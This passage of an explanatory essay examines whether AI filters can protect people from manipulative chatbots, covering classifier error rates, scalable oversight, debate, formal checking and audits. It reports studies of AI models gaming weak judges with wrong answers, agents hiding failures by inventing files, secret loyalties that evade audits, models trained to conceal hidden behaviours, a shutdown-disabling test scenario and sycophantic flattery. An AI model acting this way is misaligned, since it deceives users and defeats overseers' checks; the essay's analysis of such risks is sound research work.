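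False alarms would help to show whether people treat an alert as a reason to think or simply obey it. After a mistaken alert, people who stop to think lose a moment but can still accept a good suggestion, while people who obey will reject it. Participants also made choices after harmless messages, and the monitor sometimes flagged harmless messages, but the paper does not report whether those false alarms affected the choices.

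People can also recognise manipulation without resisting it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who correctly noticed that an assistant was steering their shopping still frequently bought what it promoted. Recognising a tactic may help people only if they also know what to do about it. DISARM raised both recognition and resistance, perhaps because it told people the chatbot's goal as well as its tactic. People who know that a chatbot is pushing risky investments have some idea how to respond, but the label "sycophancy" doesn't tell them whether to take the suggestion that came with the compliment.

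### How often an alert is right

The classifier made enough mistakes that its accuracy depends heavily on how common manipulation is. Each participant read 28 chatbot messages, 10 of which the researchers had scripted as manipulative. In the group with dismissable alerts, the classifier missed an average of 1.27 of these 10 and raised 4.07 false alarms on the other 18. It produced 12.8 alerts per person, of which 8.73, or 68 percent, were correct.

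Ten manipulative messages out of 28 is a high proportion. Suppose manipulation became rarer, but the classifier still caught 87 percent of manipulative messages and flagged 23 percent of harmless ones.

| Share of messages that are manipulative | Correct alerts per 1,000 messages | False alarms per 1,000 messages | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36% (as in the experiment) | 312 | 145 | 68% |
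| 10% | 87 | 204 | 30% |
| 1% | 9 | 224 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 226 | 0.4% |

If one message in 100 were manipulative, the user would see an alert on almost one in four messages, and about 24 out of 25 alerts would be false. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 23 percent to below 1 percent.

Nobody knows what share of everyday AI conversations involve manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a set of tests that found dark patterns in roughly half of its conversations with 14 models. But test conversations aren't a sample of everyday use, and DarkBench counts flattery, which is much more common than fraud. Serious manipulation is rarer, so a monitor that looked only for that would probably need to be more accurate.

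The script is also an imperfect record of which messages were manipulative. GPT-4o wrote new messages for every participant, and it sometimes failed to carry out a planned manipulation or manipulated without instructions. Among the messages they checked, human coders found manipulation in 88 percent of those scripted to be manipulative and 2 percent of those meant to be harmless. Some of the manipulations the classifier appeared to miss may therefore not have been manipulative. Unplanned manipulation explains few of the false alarms, however. Two percent of the 18 supposedly harmless messages is about 0.4 per person, so even if the classifier caught every unplanned manipulation, false alarms would fall only from 4.07 to about 3.7 per person. Even with that correction, only about 4 percent of alerts would be right if one message in 100 were manipulative.

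Choosing a different model would not have easily solved the problem. The researchers had compared nine freely available models on 90 messages and chosen the best. Its agreement with the script fell from 92 percent in that comparison to about 80 percent in the experiment. The worst model caught all 30 scripted manipulations but also flagged 54 of the 60 harmless messages.

A monitor could reduce the problem by judging whole conversations. At these error rates, an honest chatbot would set off about 6 alerts in 28 messages, while the manipulative one in the experiment set off about 13. A running count therefore separates the two much better than a single alert does. DISARM's interface included such a count, although it relied on the chatbot's own plan. But a count builds up slowly and works only against persuaders that manipulate often, whereas the sales chatbot needs to leave out the exit charge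 only once.

### When the monitor is wrong

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which mistaken monitors drew people away from accurate content, *Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested a smartwatch that vibrates when the wearer hears a false claim and briefly displays a correction. If a friend says that chocolate bars contain no nuts, for instance, the watch displays a note that many do. Thirty-four people watched videos with and without the watch. The researchers simulated the fact-checker, using videos whose claims others had already checked.

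The watch made people better at telling true claims from false ones, and they did more checking of their own. The study is better evidence of discernment than the chatbot experiments because participants judged true claims as well as false ones. But they relied too much on the watch when it missed a false claim or flagged a true one. The study is small and concerns factual claims in videos, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a mistaken monitor while a chatbot argued back.

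A false alarm could lead the retired woman to dismiss the chatbot's accurate point about inflation. A miss could be worse. If her filter flagged the deadline and the question about the grandchildren but not the exit charge, she might assume it had checked the rest of the offer and found nothing wrong, and so be more confident in the plan than she would have been without a filter.

The DISARM researchers similarly worry that correct warnings may create a "protective honeypot", in which an interface that exposes manipulation also reassures people that it is safe to carry on talking. They suggest that in serious cases the safest course may be to leave the conversation or ask someone other than an AI. Their participants couldn't leave early, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tags would have prompted them to.

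People might also stop paying attention to alerts. In DISARM's pilot study, 12 people tried an early version with a permanent panel listing every tactic so far. They found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it, and they saw repeated warnings as a potential burden. The researchers then kept a single compulsory notice and made the rest optional. Users would presumably stop paying attention sooner if a monitor gave many false alarms. Over-reliance and inattention call for opposite remedies, and these experiments were too short to show which would be the bigger problem after months of use.

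### Rewriting and blocking

All of these monitors left the chatbot's messages intact, so the experiments provide no direct evidence on whether filters that rewrite or block a persuader's messages protect people.

*Proactive Defense* comes closest, since one of its AI agents rewrites misleading texts. But the researchers scored the rewritten texts with software that measures features such as sentiment, toxicity and moral language, and no human read them as part of the test. The scores therefore don't measure whether the new versions persuade people less or keep the original information. Some scores also don't distinguish between the eight models that did the rewriting. The estimated effect on sadness was 0.76 for all of them, including small open models and GPT-4o.

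The rewriting agent also misses the fallacies that the detector misses, because it works from the detector's list. If the detector overlooks a red herring, the agent has no instruction to remove it. A reader might then trust the text more because a machine has supposedly cleaned it.

Errors do more harm when a filter blocks messages than when it only comments on them. If one message in 100 were manipulative, a filter that blocked everything flagged by the classifier from *AI Watchdog* would stop about 9 of the 10 manipulative messages in every thousand, but it would also remove 224 of the 990 harmless ones. A false alarm beside a message is a nuisance, but the user can still read the message. Rewriting a harmless message falls somewhere in between, and does little damage if the new version keeps all the information. An experiment with human readers could check whether it does.

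Such an experiment could have people talk to a persuader that makes some sound points and some misleading ones, with or without a rewriting filter. Afterwards the researchers would test what participants had learned and how much their views had changed. With a good filter, the retired woman would know both that her savings are losing value and that leaving the plan early is expensive.

The DISARM researchers propose another way to block manipulation. Their chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, so software that could read the plan could stop a manipulative reply before it reached the user. The software would not have to detect tactics from the reply's text, as long as the chatbot wrote an honest plan. But the company that runs the chatbot controls access to the chatbot's plans, and in the retired woman's case that company is also selling the savings plan.

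## Tests of weaker systems checking stronger ones

A company that sells savings plans can rent the most capable model on the market. The retired woman's filter has to read every message she receives, so it will probably be a smaller and cheaper model, perhaps one that runs on her phone. The argument for filters therefore depends partly on whether a system can reliably check one more capable than itself. AI developers face the same problem, which they call scalable oversight, when they use an older model to supervise the training of a newer one. Most of the evidence comes from their experiments.

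### Why checking can be easier than producing

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. No computer can find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time, but a phone can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result instantly. A mathematician may spend years on a proof that a simple program can check line by line once someone has written it in a formal language. In such cases, the checker doesn't need the producer's skill, and a wrong answer fails the check no matter how skilled the producer is.

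Multiplying two factors shows whether they are correct, but there is no agreed way to test whether a message's emphasis is misleading, and even careful readers often disagree about which messages are manipulative. A sales pitch is also harder to check than a proof because the seller chooses what to include, whereas a proof must contain everything that supports its conclusion.

Checking may also get harder as the persuader improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models produced work that was harder to criticise but were also better critics. A filter might therefore keep up with persuaders, but only if it improves along with them.

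### Turning a capability gap into odds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the odds of successful oversight change with the capability gap, meaning how much more able the checked system is than its checker. They had up to 14 language models play four games between a guard and an adversary that tries to get past it. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the guard's rating is *G* and the adversary's is *A*, the guard's chance of winning is

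*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *G*)/400)).

A guard with the same rating as its adversary wins 50 percent of the time. A guard rated 200 points lower wins 24 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9 percent.

A generally capable model isn't always good at a particular game. The researchers measured general capability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and plotted each model's game ratings against those scores. They fitted lines that can be flat at the bottom, where models are too weak to play, and at the top, where more capability no longer helps. The lines convert a gap in general capability into two game ratings, and the formula converts those into a chance of success.

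Engels and colleagues also considered chains, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so two checks with a 70 percent chance each give a 49 percent chance overall. The table shows their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of links. A single filter checking the persuader directly could at most match these figures.

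| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Guessing inflates Debate's figure, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while players who act at random almost never win the other three games. Success falls further as the adversary gets stronger. But these figures are extrapolations, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart on the general scale.

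The slopes of the lines are more encouraging for filters. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, guards' ratings rose faster with general capability than adversaries' ratings did. In Backdoor Code, adversaries' ratings rose faster, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better. If persuasion resembles the first three games, a filter whose general capability grew as fast as the persuader's would do at least as well against it over time, and the danger would come from letting the persuader's capability get further ahead of the filter's.

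Mafia resembles persuasion in some ways. The killer has to lie in conversation, win trust and turn suspicion on others. But the villagers know from the start that one player is lying, and they outnumber that player five to one. A filter has to work without that certainty, and it must avoid accusing honest chatbots as well as catch dishonest ones. Each game also has a definite answer that the researchers could score, whereas a chatbot that says only true things but selects them to favor one side has no secret identity for a guard to expose.

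### A small monitor at a car sale

In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), Coffey, Odoi and colleagues tested a situation closer to the retired woman's. One language model sold a used car to another for an asking price of $12,600. The seller had instructions to hide that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace. A third model, far smaller than the largest sellers, warned the buyer whenever it detected concealment.

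Buyers with the monitor walked away more often. But less capable buyers often accepted a bad deal even after a warning, because they could not use the warning to make a sensible counteroffer. An accurate filter may likewise fail to help a person who doesn't know what to do with its alerts. Sellers changed their behaviour when the researchers told them about the monitor, but some concealment continued.

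Like DISARM's interface, the monitor had access to the persuader's private planning, which the woman's filter would not have. It only had to detect a mismatch between the seller's reasoning and messages.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A weak judge might do better if a second strong system argued against the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this design in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

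A result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, supports the idea. Suppose someone claims that White can force a win from a given position in a board game. A judge with little time can't check this alone, because there are too many possible sequences of moves. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing the game out, since White will win if the claim is true and only if it is true. The judge only has to see who wins.

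In Irving and colleagues' analysis, a judge with limited time who checks one adviser's answer can settle questions in the class NP, whose correct answers come with a short proof. A judge who watches a debate between perfect players can settle questions in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who can reliably read the final position in the debate. The assumption about the judge may hold for a dispute about exit charges, which a clause in the contract can settle, but a dispute about whether it was unfair to bring up the grandchildren has nothing equivalent to settle it.

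Real debaters also run into the obfuscated-arguments problem. For example, a 100-step argument for a false conclusion might contain one error that neither debater can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't show the judge why. A judge who checks one step at random has a 99 percent chance of picking a sound step. A later design, prover-estimator debate, aims to reduce this risk.

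Sales material can have a similar structure. Suppose a ten-year projection for the savings plan rests on 40 assumptions, each of which inflates the final value by half a percent. No single assumption is worth disputing, but together they inflate the result by 22 percent, so a promised 100,000 euros would be about 82,000.

### What happens with real judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose which statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterward.

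| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People started below 50 percent partly because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants held a false belief about the general topic. Two other groups, which started close to 50 percent, gained 4 and 11 points from debate, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Debate probably helps people, but 57.6 percent is still close to guessing.

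Gemma, a small model of the kind that might run on a phone, did no better than chance after reading a debate between much stronger systems. Yet all six models were more accurate before the debate than people were after it. On factual questions, a filter might therefore work best if it answers before reading the persuader's case and treats any later change of answer as suspect.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model check a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. The critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker model then judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate seems to help when, as in those three pairings, the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones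 and the judge checks the critic's points instead of just summarising them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

That suggests a filter could work with little computation. A strong model could write one case against the savings plan, and the filter could check both sides. Scott Alexander's experience with cranks is also a reason to look for an opposing argument. But the evidence covers only five pairings, and it comes from programming problems and puzzles, whose answers a computer can verify.

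People may gain little from seeing both sides when they already trust one of them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to judge difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both answers first did not help them overall, although it did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

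A debater can also exploit a judge's biases. Some debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) included an argument designed to do this. Judges who mentioned the bias in their explanations sided with the debater who used it 8 times out of 13, about as often as judges who noticed nothing wrong. Of eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies, only two sided with that debater. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that checking whether claims are consistent protects people better than recognising a bias, and software can do some of that checking.

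### Formal checks

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a judgment into small facts and logical rules. A language model extracts the facts, and a program called a solver checks whether they satisfy the rules. In one example, a user asks an AI agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts the day the flight lands. The agent spends $750 but books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel stay that starts on 15 March. A language model reading the whole record might overlook the mismatch, but the solver compares the two dates and rejects the booking.

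The researchers tested the method on records of agents that hid their failures, for instance by inventing files. The agents and judges were models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, a rough measure of size. Ordinary model judges were right 78 to 85 percent of the time about the smallest agents but only 62 to 71 percent about the largest. FormalJudge stayed between 91 and 96 percent, even when the smallest model extracted the facts.

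This is good evidence that a weak checker can cope with a stronger deceiver when the checker's task is narrow enough. However, the labels treated as correct came from a vote among three leading models, so the scores measure agreement with stronger AI judges rather than with the truth. FormalJudge's accuracy was also only 64 to 84 percent on two other sets of tasks, which covered unsafe behaviour and complicated user requests.

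The method also suits agent records better than sales talk, because the records show what an agent did as well as what it claimed. Formal checking would cover some of the savings chatbot's pitch.

| Part of the pitch | Can software check it? | What the check needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her savings lose 1,600 euros of purchasing power a year | Yes | Her balance, the interest rate and the inflation rate |
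| The offer ends at midnight | Yes | A record of earlier offers |
| Silence about the exit charge | Yes, if a rule requires its disclosure | The contract and a list of required facts |
| The question about her grandchildren | No | Agreement on when an appeal to family is unfair |
| Heavy emphasis on inflation | No | Agreement on how much emphasis is fair |

The exit charge is the most useful entry because detectors that highlight manipulative phrases miss omissions. A rule could require that the amount of any early-withdrawal charge appear in the chat before the customer signs the contract. The filter would need the contract, but it wouldn't have to work out what the chatbot intended.

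Most of FormalJudge's remaining errors arose when its language model translated words into logic. Sales language would make that step harder. If the chatbot writes "growth of up to 5 percent, guaranteed", the filter has to determine whether this promises 5 percent growth or only promises not to exceed it. If the filter chooses the wrong meaning, the solver will apply valid logic to a false premise.

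### Filters can be persuaded too

A filter built on a language model reads the same arguments as the person it protects, and those arguments can mislead it too. Carro and colleagues measured this with a setup called consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer and the judge can ask it questions, as in a sales chat. The adviser defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 84.4 percent of the time before these sessions and 76.6 percent afterwards. Recchia and colleagues cite an earlier study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so were less accurate.

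Adding copies of the same filter may not help as much as adding different ones. Carro and colleagues gave panels of seven judges a mixture of true and false beliefs, then let them discuss each case after the debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, these rates were 11.1 and 27.8 percent.

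The danger is greater when a developer trains the persuader against the filter. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker judge accepted its solution. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. An even weaker judge failed sooner. A company could train a sales chatbot the same way against any filter it could get a copy of.

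Kenton and colleagues largely prevented the decline by training a critic to argue against each solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and when the researchers weakened it further, an extra round of debate made up for the loss. In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every case, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevented the critic from explaining some points clearly.

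The retired woman would need a critic to argue against the seller on her behalf, and the seller has no reason to provide one. If she supplies her own, it must be about as capable as the seller's system. That would narrow the capability gap, but a capable critic could also act against her interests.

### Limits on length and speed

The word limit worked without anyone having to judge what the critic wrote. A filter could limit a persuader in a similar way, for example by rejecting any reply longer than 55 words and showing at most one every 90 seconds. A few lines of code could enforce these limits, no argument could change them, and they would work the same way however capable the persuader became.

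In the throughput experiment described earlier, slowing AI down erased its 4.1-point lead over coached debaters, roughly a third of its usual effect of about 13 points. The remaining effect of about 9 points is close to what elite debaters achieve and nearly twice the 4.7 points that ordinary people achieve. Such a limit could therefore remove AI's measured advantage over experts, but the woman would still be talking to something about as persuasive as an elite debater.

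It is unclear whether the limit would hold AI at that level. Today's models seem to lead because they make more claims, not because they choose better ones, but a future model might choose 55 words far better than any debater. An experiment could test this by applying the same limit to weaker and stronger models.

Persuaders could also adapt to the cap. In the slowed conversations, replies were 81 percent shorter but the number of claims fell by only 68 percent, so the AI may already have been fitting more claims into each sentence. A chatbot could spread its case over several days or send a brochure, so the cap would have to cover everything a seller sends. The cap also would not limit how many people a company can talk to at once.

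A cap would probably work better alongside training than alone. Suppose, as in the simple model of boosting, that the woman starts at 55 on the scale of how sure she is about the plan and signs above 70. A persuader three times as strong as the original would move her 30 points, to 85. A cap that removed a third of the effect would leave 20 points, taking her to 75, and she would still sign. If a warning then halved the remaining effect, she would reach only 65 and wouldn't sign. Nobody has tested whether the two effects combine this way. The cap would also make the pitch easier to check, since she would read about 12 claims instead of 37.

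However, a cap restricts good and bad arguments alike. Listeners said they learned less from the slowed AI, and the same rule that protects a customer from a sales pitch would keep a patient from getting a thorough explanation from a medical chatbot. The woman could switch the cap on only for companies that want her money. Even then, a seller could use the cap as an excuse to leave things out, so it would have to allow room to disclose the exit charge, and somebody would have to decide what else the seller must disclose.

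## Whether the filter itself can be trusted

A word limit protects the retired woman no matter who programmed it. A filter that judges what the sales chatbot writes has to work in her interest as well as be capable, because a system that can spot every trick in a sales pitch could also leave one favoured seller's tricks unreported.

### The trust-transfer objection

The critics' objection that a filter only shifts trust from one AI system to another has four steps:

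1. A filter protects people only if they defer to it, at least on claims they can't check themselves.
2. Deference gives the filter power over what they believe.
3. Nobody can yet verify that the filter will use this power in their interest.
4. So people who install a filter are still exposed to an AI system that might mislead them.

Research on automation supports the first two steps. Maynard cites work in aviation and medicine showing that operators rely too much on automated advice and fail to check it even when they easily could. A filter may also gain more power than any single persuader. The sales chatbot has one conversation with the woman about one savings plan, but the filter might also read her conversations with her bank, her pharmacy and a political campaign.

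The first step is too strong for filters that show their evidence. If the filter flags an 8 percent charge for early withdrawal and points to the clause in the contract, she can read the clause, so she needs to trust the filter less. But when the filter raises no alert, she has nothing to check and has to trust it as much as before. A disloyal filter could leave out the exit charge just as the chatbot did.

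### When both systems have to fail

Advocates of filters reply that a dishonest chatbot can mislead a user who has a filter only if the filter fails too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of filters would help a chatbot deceive its user. If filters are no more likely to do this when the chatbot is dishonest, only 5 of every 100 dishonest chatbots get past them, and the risk falls twentyfold.

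The risk falls much less if persuader and filter go wrong together, which is known as correlated failure. Let *c* be the share of cases in which whatever turned the persuader against the user also turns the filter, and let *q* be the share of filters that are disloyal for unrelated reasons. The share of dishonest chatbots that get past the filter is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

With *q* at 5 percent, this gives:

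| Cases with a common cause (*c*) | Dishonest chatbots that get past the filter | Reduction in risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 10% | 14.5% | 6.9-fold |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.9-fold |
| 90% | 90.5% | 1.1-fold |

Even a small common cause limits how much improving the filter can help. When *c* is 10 percent, a filter with a *q* of only 1 percent still lets 10.9 percent of dishonest chatbots through.

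Two systems that run on the same base model don't necessarily have a high *c*. The finance company told its chatbot to hide the exit charge, but a filter running on the same model without those instructions wouldn't be directed to hide it. The danger is greater when the problem lies in the model itself. If its developer trained it to favour certain companies, for example, both the chatbot and the filter would favour them whatever their instructions.

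The twentyfold figure also leaves out the harm a disloyal filter can do when the chatbot is honest. Suppose 10 of every 100 chatbots are dishonest and 5 percent of filters are disloyal, independently of the chatbots. Loyal filters stop every dishonest chatbot, while disloyal ones rewrite messages to mislead the user in every conversation. Without a filter, the user is misled in 10 conversations out of 100. With a filter, she is misled in 5, and in 4.5 of those the chatbot is honest. The filter therefore halves the risk instead of reducing it twentyfold. If only 1 chatbot in 100 were dishonest, the filter would raise the risk from 1 percent to 5 percent.

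Under these assumptions, a filter helps only if filters are disloyal less often than persuaders are dishonest. Real filters should do better than the assumptions imply, because an advisory filter leaves the honest chatbot's message on the screen, and a filter that secretly favours one seller would mislead the user only when that seller's interests were at stake.

### Traits that pass between models

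Experiments from 2025 gave a new reason to worry about shared base models. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training. In the original experiments, the trait mostly failed to transfer when teacher and student started from different base models.

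If a company trains a filter on text from the model behind a persuader, the filter could pick up an unwanted trait from that model even if the company inspects every line and finds nothing wrong.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a training method that takes less computation because it adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent when it had none. The rate before training was 9 percent.

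Later results suggest that subliminal learning also occurs without LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found it in a small model they trained in full. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though the effect was usually much weaker when the student learned from finished text. In one model family, among students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every comparison model, the median gain was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. It was 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and training data order. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, sharing a base gave no consistent advantage.

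A filter built on a different base model is therefore safer in some kinds of training, but it can still pick up the trait. At least the trait doesn't seem to grow stronger as it passes from model to model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of models and found that they faded or held steady, except in rare runs in which the model's writing also got worse. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, so their results don't show that loyalty to a particular seller would spread the same way.

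### Models that favour their own writing

A filter may also judge text that resembles its own too leniently. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Because this measure compares rankings of the same answer, a model doesn't count as biased just for writing better answers. The bias was about half as large when the models judged whole conversations with simulated patients, and revealing which model had written each answer reduced it only slightly.

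*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) found a similar bias towards related models. Judges never saw their own text, but they still gave answers from their own model family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. The likely reason is familiarity, since judges could predict text from their own family more easily. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61 percent.

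If the finance company's chatbot and the woman's filter belonged to the same model family, the filter might rate the sales pitch as unusually convincing, even if no one intended it. But neither experiment asked models to detect manipulation. A filter could overrate a pitch's style and still detect that the exit charge is missing. Choosing a filter from another family seems a sensible precaution, if she can find out which model the seller uses.

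### Several filters from rival makers

She could install three filters from competing companies. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of working in the persuader's favor, all three would do so only once in 8,000 cases.

Rival companies probably differ in their loyalties, since each would gain from exposing another's bias, but their models' blind spots are more alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. More accurate filters may therefore be less independent of one another.

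*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts a number on the loss. If *n* forecasters make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Ten copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which made them worth only 1.4. Companies' models may not be much more independent than copies. On 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, these three would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

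That probably exaggerates the problem. The study measured error as the difference between a forecast and what happened. If two careful forecasters both give an event a 60 percent chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error even though neither made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Hard questions can mislead anyone, so even filters with nothing in common would share some failures.

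Using several filters also requires a rule for combining their results. If any one filter can raise an alert, a seller has to get past all three, but false alarms become more common. The classifier in the dark-pattern experiment flagged 23 percent of harmless messages. Three independent filters with that error rate would together flag 54 percent. Requiring at least two filters to flag a message would cut this to 13 percent, but a seller could then hide the exit charge by getting past any two of them.

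### What an audit can certify

Another reply is that a filter is easier to audit than a general assistant because it does only one job. An auditor could send a filter the same misleading sales pitches under different company names and compare how often it flags them. If it flagged 90 percent of pitches under most names but only 70 percent under a favoured one, an auditor who sent about 60 pitches under the favoured name and 60 under other names would detect the difference four times out of five.

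This test works only if the auditor knows which names to try. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question a model missed a narrow secret loyalty when they didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when they did. Checks of the training data did better. For a filter, auditors could at least list the obvious candidates, such as its maker, the maker's investors and its largest customers. Name-swapping would still miss a bias with an unexpected trigger, such as one that appears only when a customer has more than 50,000 euros. Training data that looks clean doesn't guarantee an unbiased filter either, because a model can pick up a bias from such data through subliminal learning.

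*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to look for a provider's slant by comparing its model with similar ones. The method can confirm a slant that auditors already suspect, but it can't list every slant a model has. Its results also depend on which models the auditors choose for comparison.

Searches for unknown behaviours have had mixed success. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each model not to admit its behaviour. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the behaviour.

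| Test | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Investigator with ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Investigator with the best tool | 58.0% |
| Average across tools on the hardest models | 22.2% |

The best tool used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse overall, so access to a filter's internals would not be enough to determine whether it is loyal.

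One hidden behaviour resembled a filter that is lenient with a favoured company. The models gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI developer Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. On two of the four versions, the investigator found it in 29 of 32 runs with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The tool worked because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

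These figures could understate what auditors can do, because the investigator was a fairly small model and a better one might find more. They could also be too high, because the researchers implanted the behaviours deliberately, which may make them easier to find than behaviours that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two earlier exercises with human auditors. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden aim. In the other, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

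Asking the filter about its aims can't replace other checks. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that an ordinary model with no implanted aim wrongly answered yes to 4 of 22 questions about hidden aims.

Developers already run automated audits on general models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 audits per model, 20 in each of 16 invented scenarios. In one scenario, the model is doing a routine job when it finds that it could disable a mechanism for shutting it down. Another AI model scores the transcripts, and the developer discards those in which the audited model seemed to recognise the test. The audits show how often the scoring model judged that the audited model misbehaved in those scenarios, so anyone relying on the results has to trust the scoring model too.

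A filter that passes every test could still be disloyal in rare cases. If it passes 300 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests. These results apply only to conversations like those tested, and a secret loyalty would probably appear only in unusual circumstances.

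An audit also covers only the system its auditors saw. *AuAu* (2026), a study of authoritarian tendencies in language models, notes that hidden instructions can dominate a model's behaviour and that a provider could serve one model to likely auditors and another to everyone else. The paper reports no evidence that any provider does this. As of late 2026, auditors can measure a filter's bias towards the companies they think to test and can find some hidden behaviours, but they can't certify that a filter has no hidden loyalty.

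### Assistants that changed after release

A filter that passes an audit can also change with its next update. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

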